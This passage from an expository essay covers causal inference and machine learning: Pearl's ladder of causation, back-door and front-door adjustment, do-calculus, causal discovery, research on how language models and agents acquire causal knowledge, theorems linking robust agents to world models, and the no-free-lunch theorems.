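Getting past the limit takes either a different kind of data or additional assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that the whole field needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Researchers often state these assumptions as a causal graph, which has an arrow from A to B if A is an input to the function that computes B. A dashed two-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause. The missing arrows are the strong claims, because each rules out a direct effect or a hidden common cause.

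Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the use of a graph with an invented drug. Doctors usually give it to patients with hypertension and seldom to anyone else. In this invented population, only people with a natural resistance to the disease have hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients but makes things worse for the others. Doctors can measure hypertension but not resistance. Their records would look like this:

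| Group | Share of all patients | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, drug | 21.4% | 100% |
| Hypertension, no drug | 2.4% | 70% |
| No hypertension, drug | 7.6% | 1.6% |
| No hypertension, no drug | 68.6% | 30.7% |

Overall, 74 per cent of patients who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. The drug looks excellent only because most of the people who took it were already resistant to the disease.

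The back-door criterion identifies which variables to adjust for in a case like this. A set of variables Z qualifies if none of them is an effect of X, and if Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Those paths are the "back doors", through which X and Y can be correlated without X having any effect on Y. Here the only such path runs from the drug back to hypertension, then to resistance and on to survival, and hypertension blocks it. The effect of the intervention is then

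P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z).

Hypertension affects 23.75 per cent of all patients. If everyone took the drug, the survival rate would be 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25. If nobody took it, the rate would be 0.70 × 0.2375 + 0.3066 × 0.7625 = 0.40. So more patients would die if everyone took the drug, even though the raw survival rate is higher among those who took it. That raw rate is misleading because 74 per cent of the people who took the drug had hypertension. The adjustment instead weights patients with and without hypertension by their shares of the whole population. The same table shows that a better policy would be to give the drug to everyone with hypertension and nobody else, in which case about 47 per cent of patients would survive.

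The calculation depends on the graph. Suppose instead that the drug causes hypertension, that both affect survival, and that no hidden factor affects more than one of the three. Adjusting for hypertension would then be a mistake, and the raw 74 per cent would be the right answer for giving the drug to everyone. Both graphs fit the table. Pearl similarly notes that a graph in which Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y, has no testable implications, so the estimate "must lean entirely on the assumptions". In practice a doctor would probably know which graph was right from information outside the table, since hypertension that a patient had before taking the drug can't be a result of it.

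If the causal graph is known and includes every common cause, one can compute the effect of any intervention from observations. Bareinboim and colleagues think that knowing such a graph is too much to expect in most real situations. When some common causes are hidden, the graph and observations are enough to compute some effects but not others. They give two models that produce the same observations and have the same graph, in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

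Pearl's do-calculus extends the method to graphs where the back-door criterion fails. It has three rules for rewriting a formula until every "do" has disappeared:

1. Ignore an observation: P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w).
2. Replace an action with an observation: P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w).
3. Ignore an action: P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w).

Each rule applies if Y is independent of Z, given X and W, in a copy of the graph with certain arrows deleted. All three rules delete the arrows into X. The second also deletes the arrows out of Z, which leaves only back-door connections between Z and Y. If Z and Y are independent in the remaining graph, Y has the same distribution whether we observe Z or set it. The third rule instead deletes the arrows into Z, except those into any member of Z that is a cause of W.

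The back-door formula follows in three steps. The first splits the effect by values of Z (hypertension), as Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P(z|do(x)). The drug doesn't affect hypertension, so the third rule turns P(z|do(x)) into P(z). Conditioning on hypertension blocks the back door, so the second rule turns P(y|do(x), z) into P(y|x, z).

The rules can also handle some hidden common causes. Suppose that a hidden factor affects X and Y, but that X acts on Y only through a measured variable Z, which the hidden factor doesn't affect directly. Nothing distorts the relation between X and Z, so the effect of X on Z is just P(z|x). The effect of Z on Y has a back door through X, which one can block by adjusting for X. Joining the two gives the front-door formula:

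P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(z|x) Σ_x′ P(y|z, x′) P(x′).

Every term on the right-hand side comes from observations, even though nobody has measured the hidden factor. The formula depends on the assumption that X affects Y by no other route.

Several researchers have proved that the do-calculus is complete. If a graph and the available data determine an effect, some sequence of the three rules will derive it. If no sequence does, then two models with that graph and those data give different values for the effect, and no other method could find it without more information. A program can therefore detect when to stop searching. Bareinboim (2025) describes an inference engine that takes a question, a model and a set of data and reports whether the answer can be computed.

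### What experiments add

An experiment replaces the mechanism that normally sets X. In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so hidden factors no longer influence the choice. With the matching coins, a million observations would not show whether Y copies X or both follow a hidden coin, but setting X to 1 ten times would provide evidence. Y will be 1 every time if it copies X, whereas the chance of that is 1 in 1,024 if both follow a hidden coin.

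Experiments need no causal graph, but some are too expensive or unethical, and others are impossible because nobody can control the variable. A trial measures an average over its participants, so applying the result to other people requires some assumption about how they differ from the participants. As the drug models showed, even a perfect trial may not determine what caused one person's recovery.

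### Finding the direction of cause without experiments

Researchers in causal discovery try to learn the graph itself from data. The matching coins example shows that they cannot do this without assumptions, and which assumptions help depends on the case.

One approach uses independences between variables. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a bell rings if at least one of them gets heads. The coins are independent of each other, but each is correlated with the bell. If the bell affected the coins, or if all three had a common cause, one would expect the coins to be correlated too. A learner can therefore infer that the bell causes neither coin. Some causal structures cannot be distinguished this way. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, then X and Y are independent once Z is known, but the same is true if Y affects Z and Z affects X. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models, one with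 each structure, that produce identical observational data, although setting X changes Y in only one of them.

Even the inference about the bell assumes faithfulness, meaning that any independence in the data comes from missing connections in the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. If the bell rings only when exactly one coin lands heads, which is XOR again, every pair of variables is independent even though the coins completely determine the bell. Exact cancellation like this is rare in the measure-zero sense, but with limited data, effects that nearly cancel look much the same. Pearl calls the assumptions behind causal discovery "mild" and says that in some circumstances they narrow the possible models enough to answer a causal question.

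A learner can sometimes tell which of two variables is the cause by making assumptions about noise. Let X be the roll of a fair die, and let Y := X + N, where N is 0 or 1 depending on a separate fair coin toss. Whatever X is, Y exceeds it by 0 or 1 with equal probability. But the uncertainty about X depends on Y. If Y is 1, X must be 1, and if Y is 7, X must be 6, but if Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4. X is therefore not a function of Y plus independent noise. A learner who assumes that effects are always functions of their causes plus independent noise, and that there is no hidden common cause, can conclude that X causes Y. The method fails for some forms of noise. For example, if the relation is linear and both X and the noise follow a bell curve, the data fit equally well in either direction.

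Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that new assumptions have made some previously unsolvable cases of causal discovery solvable. The original impossibility results still hold without those assumptions. In the die example, if the noise can take any form, a model in which Y causes X can produce exactly the same data.

Differences between environments can also help show which variable causes the other. Suppose that X = 1 for 50 per cent of patients at one hospital and 90 per cent at another. At both hospitals, Y = 1 for 80 per cent of patients with X = 1 and 20 per cent of those with X = 0. If X causes Y, the hospitals differ only in how common X = 1 is. If Y causes X, they must differ both in how common Y = 1 is (50 per cent at the first and 74 per cent at the second) and in how X responds to Y (among patients with Y = 1, 80 per cent have X = 1 at the first and 97 per cent at the second). A learner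 who assumes that only one mechanism differs between the hospitals, and that X and Y have no hidden common cause, will conclude that X causes Y.

None of this helps with the matching coins. The example has no noise and no third variable, and if both coins start to land on 1 more often, either mechanism could explain the change. An environment in which something disturbs X alone would help, but such a disturbance is effectively an experiment.

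### How much the theorem rules out

Taken literally, Pearl's rule about levels is too strong. The theorem concerns the collapse of a whole level, and data from lower levels can sometimes answer a particular question from a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which patients choose between an AI physician and a human doctor. Among those who choose the AI, 90 per cent survive, compared with 80 per cent of those who choose the human. When a trial assigns patients at random, the order reverses, with 88.75 per cent surviving under the AI and 93.75 per cent under the human.

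Observation and experiment together can answer the counterfactual question of how patients who chose the human doctor would have done with the AI. Three quarters of patients choose the AI, and 90 per cent of them survive with it. In the experiment, the survival rate with the AI is 0.8875. If s is the unknown survival rate with the AI for the remaining patients, then 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × s = 0.8875, so s = 0.85. These patients would have done better with the AI. The same calculation shows that about 98 per cent of those who chose the AI would have survived with the human, so the best policy is to give all patients the doctor they did not choose.

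Data that don't determine an answer can still limit it enough to be useful. Suppose that in a randomised trial 90 per cent of treated patients recover and only 10 per cent of untreated ones do. The treatment must have helped at least 80 per cent of patients, so at least eight in nine of the treated patients who recovered would not have done so without it. That is enough for a court that only needs to know whether the treatment more likely than not caused a patient's recovery.

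The "almost always" in the theorem is also open to question, since nature and engineers don't draw mechanisms at random. A light switch is much like Y := X, so many machines may belong to the exceptional set, or come close enough for practical purposes. This is a fair objection to the claim about counterfactuals, but not to the claim about interventions, because level 2 never collapses to level 1 for any model. Even with a light switch, someone who had only watched the switch and the lamp could not rule out that a hidden mechanism controls both.

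A more basic objection is that interventions may not always make sense. In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that he doesn't think the do-operator "makes sense as a general construct", though he strongly agrees with the book's division of labour between qualitative causal models and quantitative statistics. Body weight shows why one might doubt that it does. People lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, with very different effects on their health, so "set this person's weight to 70 kilos" doesn't describe a single action. Bareinboim and colleagues mention philosophical doubts about both interventions and counterfactuals, but reply that all three levels exist if one accepts that a structural causal model can represent the subject. That answers the doubts only for people who accept the model. For a variable like weight, the remedy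 is to specify the action more exactly.

Others worry that causal conclusions rest on assumptions that nobody can test. Loftus (2024), in *Position*, accepts that causal models assume more than predictive ones, but argues that the extra assumptions allow them to support more conclusions. He adds that an experiment can refute the claim that X causes Y without affecting a model that only predicts Y from X. People who avoid causal models often draw causal conclusions anyway. Loftus cites a review of observational studies published in four top medical journals in 2010. The authors recommended a medical practice in 56 per cent of the studies, and called for a randomised trial to confirm their results in only 14 per cent of those. If researchers state their assumptions openly, critics can at least examine them.

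How much the theorem limits machine learning depends on the data the machine learns from. In the abstract of his 2018 paper, Pearl wrote that seven tasks, including predicting the effects of policies, were beyond "current machine learning systems". In a later version, Pearl (2018) changed this to "associational learning systems", which is closer to what the theory supports. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning under level 2, because a program that tries actions and observes their results is running experiments. A language model learns from text that includes reports of experiments and people's causal claims, so its data don't come only from passive observation of the world.

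## How language models and agents obtain causal knowledge

A language model is trained mostly by predicting the next token in text that people wrote. This kind of prediction belongs to the lowest level of the ladder of causation, and the Causal Hierarchy Theorem rules out deriving the effects of actions from observations alone. Yet language models correctly answer many questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

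### Causal models that people wrote down

Pearl tested ChatGPT on a story from *The Book of Why*, his popular book on causation. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire, and a prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. He would not, because the second rifleman's shot was enough to kill him. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl told his co-author, Dana Mackenzie (2023), that the chatbot first digressed into the dangers of shooting people, but after some prompting gave an answer he graded A+. He said he'd had to "reconsider my proof" that nobody can answer causal questions from observations, because he had not allowed for text that contains causal information.

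The proof still holds, because it doesn't cover text that states what causes what. A million recorded pairs from the two coins that always match do not show whether Y copies X or both follow a hidden coin. But if the record includes a note from the engineer who built the device, explaining that a wire from X sets Y, a learner that can read the note and trusts it knows that setting X to 1 will make Y equal 1. The note gives the same information as an arrow from X to Y in a causal graph. Much of the text that language models learn from also states causal relations.

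Pearl later settled on much the same explanation. In The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, a podcast interview, he points out that language models take in articles by physicians who have already interpreted samples of smokers and non-smokers, rather than the samples themselves. The models therefore have information from the ladder's higher levels and do not violate its restrictions. Their answers also inherit the physicians' biases. He concedes that nobody has worked out how a language model condenses all this writing, so it may do more than copy.

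In 2023 Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and two colleagues defended the copying view in *Causal Parrots*, arguing that language models may "talk causality" but are not causal. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) summarise the argument before disputing it in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. According to Willig and his co-authors, a language model finds correlations between causal facts and the sentences that describe them. It can therefore "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and should not be expected to generalise.

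Researchers can test for recitation by keeping a problem's structure and changing its wording, so that a model can't answer from a remembered sentence. Pearl told Mackenzie that ChatGPT would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculation with the same structure as the firing squad. In the Causal Bandits Podcast's *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, recorded in 2024, the host Alex Molak described a more systematic test by Zhijing Jin, Bernhard Schölkopf and others. Their program generates short stories, with known answers, for all three levels of the ladder of causation. Language models did much worse when a story used bare names such as X and Y instead of familiar objects.

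That is roughly what one would expect from a parrot, though Molak remarked that people are similar. Both observations are old for this field, and Pearl's is based on one person's conversations with a chatbot. Pearl prefers such small puzzles to large benchmarks on topics like Covid-19 because he knows the right answer when there are only four variables.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

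Lampinen and colleagues object that passive data can record interventions as well as observations. A scientific paper, for example, can report the results of an experiment to readers who did not run it. The internet contains many descriptions of experiments, including programmers' accounts of changing one line at a time to find a bug. They ask whether a learner could learn how to experiment from such material and apply the method to something new.

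They first argue that nothing rules this out in principle. They consider an agent that learns from demonstrations by an expert who faces a different causal graph each time. The expert sets every variable in turn, watches what changes, and then uses the results to reach some goal. The agent can easily learn to imitate these experiments because they follow a fixed routine. When it carries out the routine on a new graph, the results of its interventions are enough to determine the graph. The agent must then use those results to choose a good action, and they contain all the information it needs.

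The argument assumes a finite number of variables, no causal loops, and effects simple enough for the routine to reveal. Above all, it assumes that the agent can intervene after training. It shows only that success is possible, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether trained agents would succeed in experiments.

In one of them, the world had five variables, A to E, connected by a new random graph in every episode. The agent could experiment for five steps and then had to make a chosen variable as large as possible. It learned only by imitating the expert's recorded actions. In all the training graphs, D had no direct or indirect effect on E. The researchers then tested the agent on graphs in which E depended mainly on D.

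The agent earned close to the best possible reward on these graphs. Simple rules of thumb, such as repeating whichever experiment gave the goal variable its highest value or relying on correlations, can also earn some reward. But the agent's choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched any of these rules. Only observing the new graph, without intervening, was not enough, as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem would suggest.

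In another version, only five of the ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue indicated which five. The agent learned to experiment only on those, even when the combination had not appeared in training.

A harder task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these properties, but it wasn't told which property. It could first use a "magic wand" to change an object's features and see whether picking the object up then brought a reward. Agents learned the task more easily if they also had to predict short explanations during training, such as that shape was the property that mattered.

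Explanations helped even more in a variant in which agents did not run experiments. The rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards alone which property mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

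Lampinen and colleagues also described the wand task in words to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction. They gave it four worked examples in which the important property was always one of the same two out of three, then tested it on an episode where the third property was the important one. It could solve such episodes only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

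These are small worlds with few variables and a short list of permitted experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that real causal structures are far messier. They also chose the examples for Chinchilla based on how well those examples worked on the two properties already covered. But the results show that a passively trained system can do more than repeat causal facts from its training data.

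When Molak asked Pearl about this work, Pearl gave his usual answer, that someone who copies another person's model of the world has not learned it from data. He called the outcome a "salad of rumors". This answer fits a language model that can state that smoking causes cancer, but it does not quite fit the five-variable agent. No demonstration contained an effect of D on E, so the agent could not have copied it. The agent copied a method for finding effects and used it to find this one.

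### Interventions through trial, error and tools

A program trained by reinforcement learning runs its own experiments. In the interview with Mackenzie, Pearl agreed that this goes beyond association, but placed it only at "level one and three-fourths". A program that tries two chess moves many times can learn which wins more often. He argued that it cannot infer anything from this about a move it has never tried, or predict what happens if it does two things together that it has only done separately.

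Trials of two medicines taken separately don't show what the medicines do in combination. Suppose that each one alone lowers blood pressure by ten points. Together they might lower it by twenty, or by ten if they act on the same receptor, or they might poison the patient. A trial of the combination would help, as would a causal model of how the medicines act. Chess is a less convincing example of this problem, because most chess programs have the rules built in, and the rules are a model that gives the immediate consequences of moves that nobody has tried.

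A language model can also act on the world through tools. If it changes one setting in a computer program and runs the program again, it has performed an experiment, however it was trained. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models trained on text may be able to use tools successfully partly because they learned experimental strategies passively. They add that many deployed models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which may explain part of this success.

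A model that learns by imitating someone else's actions can mistake its own actions for evidence, an error that learning by acting for itself avoids. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug only after seeing signs of a disease on an X-ray, but the written records omit the X-rays. In the records, a prescription is strong evidence that the patient has the disease. A model that imitates these records might prescribe the drug without any sign of the disease, then treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient is ill. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a remedy proposed by Ortega and others, but it requires an expert who is available to the learner during training, so a fixed set of records is not enough.

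### Why a robust agent must have a causal model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes well with changes in its environment must have acquired a causal model, regardless of its design or training.

The theorem has these premises:

- A finite set of variables, each with finitely many values, describes the environment, and the set includes every common cause. The agent need not observe them all.
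- The agent makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. Its decision does not change any environment variable that affects the payoff.
- No single decision is best whatever the environment is like.
- The agent chooses the best policy after every "local" intervention, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for instance by fixing it or flipping it. The agent knows which change has taken place.

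One can then use the agent's choices and the payoff rule to reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. This works for almost all environments, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero, as in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The exceptions include environments where a variable affects the spread of the payoff but not its average.

The matching coins illustrate the main step of the proof. An agent gets one point if it correctly guesses the value of Y. Someone offers it a lottery that always sets X to 1. With probability q the lottery leaves Y alone, and otherwise it sets Y to 0. Let p be the probability that Y = 1 when only X is set to 1. Under the lottery, Y equals 1 with probability qp, so the best guess is 1 if qp is above one half and 0 if it is below.

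If Y copies X, then p = 1, and the agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 as q passes one half. If both coins follow a hidden coin, p is one half, and the agent guesses 0 for every q below 1. An observer can therefore tell the two mechanisms apart by varying q and noting where the guess changes. Under an intermediate mechanism, the agent might switch at q = 0.625. Then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

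The observer can find the corresponding probability for X = 0 in the same way. If the two probabilities differ, X affects Y. For larger environments, Richens and Everitt begin with the variables that directly influence the payoff, work out how each responds to its causes, and then move back to the causes of those causes. The agent's single decision therefore reveals relations between variables that the agent may never have seen.

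Real agents make mistakes, so a further theorem covers agents whose average payoff falls short of the best possible by at most δ. The observer can still recover an approximate causal model from such an agent. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model of the environment can work out good decisions after any of these changes, and for other payoffs too.

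In this theorem, "learned" means only that an outsider could extract the model from the agent's behaviour, so a table of correct decisions would qualify. Pearl says in the Peterman Pod interview that faking causal understanding amounts to having it, because faking is so hard. For 20 on-off variables, each of which can be switched on, switched off or left alone, the table would have to cover 3²⁰ interventions, or about 3.5 billion, before counting mixtures of them. No realistic training set lists the right decision for each. Pearl allows one exception, where the system copies the answers from the internet.

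The robustness premise requires the agent to cope with every local change to every relevant variable. Nobody has shown that any existing system does this, and people would fail too. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, though less. The condition that the decision does not affect the environment also excludes most control problems. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop this condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that, judging by its title, does so.

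This theorem supports much of what Pearl says, although people sometimes take it as a rebuttal. It shows that an agent needs knowledge from the second level of Pearl's ladder, the effects of interventions, to be robust. It does not show that training will supply that knowledge. If the training data cannot determine the causal structure, the agent cannot become robust.

A program can learn to diagnose a disease from whether a patient has a fever, using hospital records that show how often the two occur together. A drug that suppresses fever leaves the disease in place, while a vaccine against the disease makes fever rarer. To handle both changes, the program must know that the disease causes the fever, but the records alone do not establish which causes the other. Temperature readings from a vaccinated town could establish this, because they would show that preventing the disease reduces fever.

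The theorem implies that any training that produces a sufficiently robust agent would also produce a causal model. This counts against the idea that engineers have to build the model by hand, and it is consistent with Sutton's preference for general methods.

### What long-range goals require

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. A world model here is a table giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Many researchers had hoped that agents could do without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly.

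The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state in full, that the probabilities stay fixed, that every state is reachable from every other, and that at least two actions are available. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and later another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. One can then recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

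√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses either-or goals, which the agent can meet in one of two ways. For example, an agent might have to press a button 100 times when the button works 30 per cent of the time. Before pressing it, the agent steps left to bet that the button will work at most k times, or right to bet that it will work more than k times. A competent agent steps right when k is 10 and left when k is 50, and the value of k at which it switches, near 30, reveals the button's probability of working. A less competent agent may choose wrongly when the two bets are almost equally good, but not when one is much better, so it still switches near the right value. More presses give a more precise estimate of the probability.

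For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have the probability right to within about 0.03 if it keeps this up for goals with 5,001 steps. But for a rare transition with P = 0.01, an agent with δ = 0.1 may be off by 0.02 when n is 51, twice the probability itself, so it may know almost nothing about how likely the transition is.

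The requirement does not apply to agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent whose choices are optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its behaviour.

They also tested the extraction on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's premise by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents mastered longer goals. The agents had learned from records of randomly chosen actions. Those records were data from a randomised experiment, which gives much better evidence about causes than passive observation.

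A world model in this sense contains less than a full causal model. Suppose each state has two variables, X and Y. The transition probabilities give the chance of each pair of values after each action, which is enough for planning, but they generally don't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X within a single time step. An agent can therefore reach any goal in a familiar environment without knowing the causal direction, although it would need to know it if somebody started changing X directly. Richens and colleagues suggest that agents' abilities may form a ladder that matches Pearl's ladder of questions.

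They conclude that no "model-free path" leads to general agents. They acknowledge that the theorem shows that an agent contains a model, but not that it uses the model to plan. The theorem also leaves open what happens when part of the state is hidden, as it nearly always is outside games and simulations. They infer that training an agent to pursue long-range goals in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that part of the world, which hidden causes and scarce data make difficult.

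### Pearl's forecast and his test

Pearl does not think that larger language models will reach general AI. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast Making Sense, he told Sam Harris that the field needs a fundamental breakthrough and that more data and computation will not provide it. He cited the mathematical limits of the ladder of causation. He argued that today's language models summarise world models that people have written down, and that if they were given raw hospital data instead, they would be limited by the rule that correlation does not yield causation.

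The mathematics supports only part of Pearl's forecast. The ladder's limits apply to any system that has only raw hospital records, however large the system is. But Pearl's own explanation of the firing squad makes clear that a larger language model would not be restricted to such records. It would still have the text, and it might have tools to run experiments. His forecast also assumes that such a model will not learn to form and test its own causal hypotheses. That is an empirical claim, and Lampinen's small agents are some evidence against it.

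On the Peterman Pod, he proposed settling it by giving the system raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, letting it choose experiments to run, and seeing whether it can work as an automated scientist without access to articles on the internet. He believes that today's language models would fail.

The test has to allow experiments, because without them it could be impossible for anyone to pass. The ban on articles is less clear. If it only means that the system may not look things up, a language model will still remember thousands of papers on smoking. If it means training a model without any such text, the model may also lose its command of language, and no human scientist has had to work under that condition. A fairer test would use a subject that nobody has written about, such as a simulated world with invented laws. Lampinen's random graphs were a small version of this, though the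 agents could learn from an expert's demonstrations.

Pearl is pessimistic only about language models on their own. He suggests combining them with the calculus of interventions and counterfactuals, and says, "I don't see any impediment to this combination to bring us to AGI level". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for general AI.) In the hypertension example, the causal part of such a system would derive the back-door formula from the graph, and the learned part would estimate the survival rates in the formula. Pearl told Causal Bandits Podcast that researchers already know how to build such hybrids. Somebody still has to supply the graph, or the system has to discover it by experiment.

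His test would also be hard to apply to real research. Suppose a company announced that its language model had helped discover an enzyme, and a group of biologists replied that they had already studied the enzyme for years and shared their findings with the model.

If those findings contained the central idea, the causal knowledge would have come from people, as it did in the answer about the firing squad. If the language model proposed the idea before it received the findings, or chose the experiment that confirmed it, the case would be closer to what Pearl has in mind. Telling which happened would require a dated record of what the model received and what it suggested. Even in the second case, the model would not pass the strict form of Pearl's test, because it would have learned its biology from articles written by people.

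## Predicting unseen cases without assumptions

Pearl's limit concerns the effects of actions. But even at the lowest level of his ladder, where a learner only observes, the cases it has seen do not determine what the next one will be like.

### From Hume to the no-free-lunch theorem

The philosopher David Hume described this problem in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that even after two things have often occurred together, we have "no reason to draw any inference" about things we have not yet experienced. We cannot justify such inferences by pointing out that they have usually worked so far, because expecting them to keep working is another inference of the same kind. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a website on the modern results, traces the idea from this passage through papers of 1980 and 1994 to a theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996.

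A small example illustrates most of the theorem. A learner has to find a yes-or-no function of three bits, and it has seen the labels of six of the eight possible inputs.

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |

Four functions fit the six known labels, one for each way of filling in the two missing ones. The function seems to copy the first bit, and if it does, both missing labels are 1.

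| The label is 1 when... | 110 | 111 | Correct answers if the learner guesses 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the first bit is 1 and the second is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the first bit is 1 and the other two are not both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the first bit is 1, and the second is 0 or the third is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the four functions, the learner gets one of the two unseen inputs right. It would do no better by guessing 0 and 0, or by tossing a coin. For each unseen input, two of the functions give 1 and two give 0, so any guess is right for exactly half of them.

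Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that this holds in general when learners are scored only on inputs outside the training set. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) summarise the result, every learner has an average accuracy of 50 per cent on unseen examples, over all yes-or-no problems. Wolpert applied the result to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some of the data and choosing whichever method predicts it best. Averaged over all problems, cross-validation does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that predicts the held-back data worst.

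### The same result for search

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a similar theorem about search. For example, if each of three closed boxes may or may not hold a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher can open two of the boxes. The first box opened holds a prize in four of the arrangements, whichever box it is. The second holds a prize in half of the arrangements that are still possible, even if the searcher chose it based on what was in the first. So every strategy finds at least one prize in exactly six of the eight arrangements.

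In the general theorem, a problem f assigns a value to each of a finite number of candidates. An algorithm a evaluates m different candidates and gets a list of values, d. The theorem states that

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) is the same for every algorithm a,

where the sum runs over all possible problems. Any score that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for all algorithms. One would expect a program looking for the highest point to do better by climbing than by descending. Over all possible landscapes it does not, because in most of them the height of one point has nothing to do with the height of its neighbours.

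The theorem covers only algorithms that learn about a problem by evaluating candidates. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, a method that uses the known structure of a problem to discard groups of candidates at once. Subtracting the equations of two lines to find where they cross would fall outside the theorem for the same reason. The theorem counts how many different candidates an algorithm evaluates, not how long it runs.

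Wolpert and Macready show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets, meaning how closely its way of searching matches the probabilities of those problems. They do not conclude that search is futile, but they warn that success on a few test problems is weak evidence about others.

### A bad task for every learner

Every learner risks doing badly on some task, whatever its average error rate, as Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David show in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). Their result covers any learner for yes-or-no questions that sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner, there is a task on which its error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some function labels every input of that task correctly. The error rate covers all inputs, including those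 in the training set.

The proof has four steps.

1. Choose 2m inputs and consider all 2²ᵐ ways of labelling them. Each labelling defines a task, in which the examples are random draws from the chosen inputs.
2. The learner sees at most m of the inputs, so at least half remain unseen. Averaged over all labellings, it gets half of the unseen ones wrong, as in the three-bit example. Its average error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
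3. If the average over all labellings is at least 1/4, then at least one labelling has an expected error of at least 1/4.
4. For that labelling, let p be the probability that the error is 1/8 or more. The error is never above 1, and otherwise it is below 1/8, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

The condition on m is easy to meet. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a patient allow 1,048,576 different sets of answers, so the theorem applies to any study with fewer than half that many patients, or 524,288. Each further question doubles that limit.

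But the task a learner does badly on depends on the learner. Another learner that happens to favour the right labelling will do the same task perfectly. The theorem therefore shows that no learner is guaranteed to do well on every task, but it leaves open whether one learner could handle all the tasks people care about.

Ruling out some labellings in advance can make a guarantee possible. If the three-bit learner knows that the function copies one of the bits or its opposite, only six candidates remain. When the true function copies the first bit, the label of 000 eliminates the three opposites, the label of 001 eliminates the third bit, and the label of 010 eliminates the second. The learner can then predict the other five labels from these three. The predictions may be wrong if the function is not one of the six candidates.

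*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the central theorem of classical learning theory, which concerns the capacity of a search space, roughly its flexibility in fitting any data. For yes-or-no questions, the capacity is the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates in the space can label in every possible way. If it is finite, then with enough examples a learner's error on the training data is probably close to its error on new data from the same source. If it is infinite, no such guarantee exists. A single threshold unit with two inputs has a capacity of three, because it can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but any four points have some labelling it cannot produce. For the corners of a square, one such labelling is XOR. The same limited flexibility that keeps the unit from computing XOR therefore gives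 it the guarantee about new data.

A small capacity guarantees only that the learner will find nearly the best candidate in its search space. This guarantee is worth little if all the candidates are bad, so somebody must still judge which search space suits the problem.

### An average over worlds unlike ours

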